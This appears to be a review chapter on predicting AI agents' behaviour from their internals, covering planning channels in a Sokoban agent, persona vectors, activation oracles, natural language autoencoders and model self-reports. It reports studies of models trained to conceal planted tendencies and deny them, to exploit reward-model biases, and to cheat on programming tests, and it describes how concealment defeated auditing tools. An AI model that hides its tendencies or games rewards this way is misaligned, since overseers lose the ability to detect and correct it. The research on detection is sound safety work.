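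The probe predicted box directions furthest ahead, with at least 90% of box moves correct 50 steps in advance. Some of the failed edits made with the probe would have pushed a box into an obvious trap, which the agent seems to avoid. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided such a trap.

In most cases, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it made a better one and followed that. Someone who knew only the edited plan would expect the agent to carry it out. Knowing that the agent was trying to get the boxes onto the targets would help them predict that it would recover, though not what its new plan would be.

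The agent's plan, however, can explain behaviour that looks pointless given its goal. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the decoded plans had an average F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The plans also improved faster during the circles. Making the agent wait six steps before moving eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent apparently circles to gain time to plan, so someone who can see that its plan is unfinished has reason to expect the circling.

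### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't necessary. Many of the network's 96 channels each stand for a direction. If a "push right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box is there. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

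The researchers tested these labels by erasing the information that channels carried over from earlier steps and letting the network recompute their activations from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 channels they had classed as holding the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

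Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly above the earlier probe's best result. For the agent's own direction, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues say the results improved because the earlier probes had also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. A probe's reading can therefore be accurate and partly causal while still including activations that have no causal effect.

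With the channels identified, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. Weights that respond to the picture activate the channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy the activation in a "push right" channel one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Similar weights work backward from the targets.
3. If the route can't continue in a straight line, weaker connections pass the activation to a channel for another direction.
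4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it.
5. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers disabled the connections between two competing directions in one level, both routes stayed active, as this account predicts. They also used the account to help the agent with larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes from fading. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts, though 21 of the original network's 96 channels remained hard to interpret.

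These local rules show where a description in terms of goals goes wrong. The plan channels don't represent a route's length. The network takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shortest because each round of computation extends a route by only a few squares. Training penalised every step, so we would expect the agent to want the shortest route, and that is a good summary of its behaviour on ordinary levels. But the researchers used the rule to make the agent take the longer of two routes, a choice we could predict from the rule but not from a preference for the shortest route.

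Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network builds and revises plans, but the evidence that it assigns them values is weaker, because it relies on treating the strength of a route's activation as a kind of value. The 2024 paper looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by comparing the values of several plans. The later account of competing routes makes some form of comparison more plausible.

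### Craftax and transplanted weights

Sokoban rewards long plans, but its task is always the same. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, an agent can gather resources, make tools and fight monsters in many different orders, so we might expect it to keep track of its current goal. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find such a goal inside an agent with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps.

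Linear probes for the agent's likely goals, including intermediate ones, were accurate, but so were probes given only the observation. In Craftax, what the agent can see and is carrying often makes the next step obvious. Adding the probes' weights to the activations also failed to give the agent a different goal.

The failed edits are more informative than the tie between the probes. The position of the cheese in a maze is just as easy to read from the picture as from channel 55, but editing the channel still changed where the mouse went. In Craftax, neither probing nor editing revealed a goal. This doesn't rule out a goal stored in a form that a linear probe can't read, or one that nobody thought to look for.

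A second approach changed the agent's weights directly. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy did. Copying other sets of weights made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

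The extra training created the changes to these weights, and the penalty encouraged it to keep them small, so the changes don't show that the agent keeps its goals there. In the corridor, changing four weights was enough to make network A avoid food, although A has no separate place where its goal is stored. The weights that mattered in Craftax also seemed to be tied to particular goals, with no common slot that could hold whichever goal one chose.

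*Searching for Goals* interprets the results as evidence of goal-conditioned reflexes without long-range reasoning towards goals, but calls the weight experiments inconclusive. On this reading, the transplant for cows strengthens an existing tendency to attack cows in certain conditions. "It wants to kill cows" and "it attacks cows when it sees them" both predict a higher score, so the scores don't favour either description. The two descriptions would make different predictions if no cow were in view but the agent had passed one earlier. An agent that wanted to kill cows and could plan would go back for it, while one with only the reflex would carry on with what it was doing.

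## Reading tendencies inside language models

The search for a goal inside the Craftax agent was inconclusive, partly because nobody knew what form such a goal would take. Researchers who study language models usually look for tendencies, a looser notion than goals, such as flattering users or recommending risky investments. They can describe a tendency in a sentence, collect examples of it and look for activations that correlate with it. These methods explicitly model the agent's tendencies, so the main thing to test is whether activations are more useful than text for predicting what the agent will do.

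Reading a model's activations can't add much to the prediction of a single reply, because anyone who has the weights and the prompt can run the model and read the reply. Reading the activations first saves a few seconds, which matters only to someone who wants to stop a harmful reply before it appears. The gain would be much larger if activations on an ordinary prompt could be used to predict how the model would act in situations that nobody has tested.

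### A direction for each trait

Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition and gives a recipe for finding its direction among a model's activations. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

1. Write one instruction that asks for the trait and another that asks for its opposite.
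2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction, in five wordings. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. Have a second language model score every answer, and keep those that are coherent and clearly follow the instruction.
4. Average the activations at one layer while the model writes the evil answers, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract.

The result is the persona vector,

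v = (average activation, evil answers) − (average activation, harmless answers).

To see how far a new activation h points in this direction, we calculate its projection,

(h · v) / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for flattering answers and (1, −1) for blunt ones. Then v is (4, 3), with length 5. The two averages have projections of 5.2 and 0.2. A new activation of (2, 4) has a projection of 4, so it lies nearer to the flattering side.

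A predictor can use the projection at the end of a prompt to forecast how strongly the reply will show the trait. It can also run the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and treat a rise in the average projection as a sign that the trait has grown stronger. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors.

Both forecasts need to be compared with predictions made from text alone. If some prompts tell the model to be cruel, anyone who reads them can predict cruel replies, and a high correlation between projection and cruelty proves little. A fair test would use prompts that look equally innocent to a reader but lead to different replies. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious comparison is to sample a few dozen replies and count the cruel ones.

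Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the vectors by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.2 gives a push one-fifth as long as a typical activation. They steered the model on 20 neutral prompts not used to compute the vectors, and a second model scored the replies for the trait. The traits became stronger, so the vectors affect behaviour on new prompts.

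Vectors extracted from early versions of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, also steered the finished chat assistant, even when the early version had completed only about 0.22% of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to continue text). Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, or an angle of more than 70 degrees. Two quite different directions can therefore push the same model towards the same trait, which makes it hard to equate the trait with either one.

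### Is the direction only a correlate?

Evil answers may differ from harmless ones in other ways, such as mentioning crime more often or sounding more theatrical, and the vector will include those differences too. It may therefore capture a correlate of the trait and work only for prompts like those used to find it.

Later work partly supports this worry. *VSPO* (2026) reports that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they apply it, and that one vector may mix several attributes. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), steering vectors can also work better on some prompts than on others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable, which means roughly that behaviour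 alone can't show which vector is the right one. For example, if later layers ignore some part of the activations, as network A ignores its extra unit h3, we can add anything to that part of the vector without changing what the model does.

A correlate of a behaviour can predict it well without causing it, just as a barometer forecasts storms although moving its needle can't cause one. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells' directions for the "Big Five" personality traits were effective for reading the traits but less effective for steering. However, a correlate may stop tracking the behaviour after a distribution shift, when reliable prediction is most needed.

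Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured this in GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears once. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Fifteen of the features responded strongly to particular names. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 3.7 points, and removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for its name by 0.7 points. With all fifteen removed, the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts.

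The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects. When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the features often still responded as before, but their influence on the answer fell sharply, which someone watching only the features would have missed. Munigety studied features for names in a tiny model, so the figures may not carry over to traits such as flattery, but a detector for a trait could fail in the same way.

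Steering provides evidence that persona vectors are more than correlates of traits, because pushing the activations along a persona vector v strengthens the corresponding trait. But a predictor needs unsteered activations to lie further along v whenever the model is about to display the trait. Steering doesn't show that they do, because the model may also produce the same behaviour in other ways.

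### Asking questions about activations

A persona vector can reveal only a trait that someone thought to define. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?", and the researchers add the activations to the placeholder tokens.

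The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about the standing instructions behind a conversation, such as the tone the assistant was told to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to reproduce up to 20 words or word-pieces from just before or after the activations. All the training activations came from the original model, but the researchers tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies with hidden properties.

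In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle read a model's activations on a prompt that didn't contain the word, and named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, the models followed hidden instructions written in a simple code. The oracle reported the instructions correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A third set of models had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender.

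Text-only methods were competitive with the oracles. The best one had the model write the *user's* next message, beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three tests and did worse on the third.

Another test comes closer to predicting actions. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary conversation mixed with bad medical advice, risky investment recommendations or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They ran each model and its original on the same innocent prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. Another language model then used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. Its guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, meaning that it typically identified the subject of the fine-tuning. An earlier method based on activations scored about the same, and text-only methods scored slightly lower.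 A correct guess of "risky financial advice" would support a prediction about how the model answers financial questions, even though the test prompt never mentioned finance, but the researchers did not score such predictions.

The oracles are unreliable. They nearly always give an answer, even when they have little evidence, and they have no way to indicate uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracles only the activations from a prompt containing a person's name. The oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The fine-tuned models themselves gave over 80% of the facts when asked directly.

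### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They train two copies of the model together. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and has to produce the activation again. Training minimises the average of

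‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking at the end of a given text.

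The descriptions sometimes indicate what the model is about to do. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. A person reading the prompt could hardly have predicted the language of the reply. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. However, they chose conversations in which the switch had happened, so the result doesn't show how often the descriptions would falsely indicate a switch.

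Interventions show that the descriptions have some connection with what the model does. In one experiment, Claude's standing instructions stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activations, converted the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change. However, the result depends on the size of the stated reward, and the experiment did not seem to work through Claude's public interface.

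Many of the statements in the descriptions are false. Claims about the input can be checked against it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstructions steadily improved. For Opus 4.6, according to the blog post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. We can't check claims about what the model is thinking in this way, and those are the claims that someone predicting its actions would want.

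The blog post also reports a more worrying experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, which compared a system trained in the normal way with one trained on deliberately false guesses by Claude. The two reached nearly the same reconstruction score, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the normal system's claims were plausible, and 0.7% of the other's. The normal system's figure had fallen from 21% during the main stage of training. A description can therefore carry enough information to rebuild an activation and still mislead anyone who takes it literally. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word accounts for much of the activation.

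Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all the tasks they use to measure progress during training. Those tasks compare one autoencoder with another and don't show that autoencoders have any advantage over reading the text.

Text is less useful for finding beliefs that the model never writes down. The researchers looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested, checking 50 tokens from each conversation. On 10 of 16 tests, descriptions of more than 5% of the conversations mentioned being tested, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned it in writing. Descriptions of 2 out of 50 ordinary coding conversations also mentioned it, but both conversations were about designing tests. More realistic prompts generally lowered the percentage. The measure can't be read as a probability, and on a test that tempts Claude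 to commit blackmail, it found less suspicion than Claude had expressed openly. The researchers also suggest that asking Claude whether a conversation came from a test might work, but they didn't compare the two methods.

### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to learn about a model's tendencies is to ask it. *Looking Inward* (2024) gave early evidence that this might work. It trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and each model predicted these better than other models trained on the same data. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

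In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) noticed a similar ability in versions of Llama 3.3 70B that they had each given one of 14 unusual tendencies, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the tendency from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Before they were trained to keep the tendency secret, the models often admitted to it when asked.

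Researchers had deliberately trained these tendencies into the models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied the ordinary tendencies of released models and found that the models' self-descriptions were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. They used nine behavioural tests and 12 model set-ups from six companies. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

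| Source of the prediction | Description of the situation only | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's statements about itself thus predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of other models was a better predictor than anything in the table, with a correlation of 0.53. Giving a model its own record on other parts of the test raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

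Asking about "you" did lead the models to predict rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections, whatever the subject.

Running the model did not easily solve this problem. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how each model behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the real test averaged only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 for a test of serious misbehaviour by agents. As with the simulations of GPT-5.4, even an exact copy of the agent is of limited use for prediction when its surroundings differ from the real ones.

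These results are compatible with *Looking Inward*, which concerned answers to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes such an answer when it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report the result. A rate across many situations is a property of the whole policy, and no single run of the network computes it. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better, but the training also changed it, so the predictions partly described the models' earlier behaviour.

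Questionnaires are slightly more informative. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they would handle everyday tasks and compared the answers with what they did as agents. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random choices. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had human ratings for nine models, and these agreed with the models' descriptions of themselves only on how wordy the models were.

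### Internal and text-only methods compared

The studies differ in how far their predictions reach and in whether they included a fair rival that used only text.

| Study | What the method predicted or found | Reach | Text-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Effect of steering on four traits | New prompts | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secrets, subject of fine-tuning | General property of the model | Better on one test of secrets, equal or worse on the rest |
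| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Language of a reply, belief about being tested | Current reply | None measured |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour, from self-descriptions | New prompts and situations | Questions about AI agents in general did as well |
| *AgentHabit* | Most common behaviour, from self-descriptions | New kind of situation | Random choice only |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted tendencies | General property of the model | Better overall |

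Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained 56 Llama models to conceal the tendencies, using two methods. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden tendency, and succeeded if any was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used only text. In each, another language model wrote many varied prompts, and the target then continued a plain document (58.0%), wrote the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or finished an answer whose opening words were already in place (51.6%). Tools that read or altered activations, including activation oracles, did worse. The worst was a steering vector for honesty, which cut the success rate to 22.3% because steered models often falsely reported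 faults, which the agent then investigated.

The averages combine very different results for different models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, the tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, they lowered it slightly. Having the target continue a plain document worked best on models that had learned from documents, presumably because the target then reproduced something like its training data. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of either type improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Neither type would help much with a future model that concealed a tendency as well as these did.

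The agent's poor use of evidence was part of the problem. For models trained to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools. The results also come mainly from one original model, and from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces of a tendency than ordinary training does.

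AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could chat with the model and read the autoencoder's descriptions could discover that it was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. When agents could search just the part of the training data that held these documents, however, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

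The descriptions did not significantly help the agents find more of the individual habits. The habit is enough to predict what the model will do with the next recipe, and an auditor can find it by asking for recipes. The motive matters for the five biases that the model had read about but had never learned to exploit, because an auditor who knew only the observed habits would have no reason to expect them or test for them.
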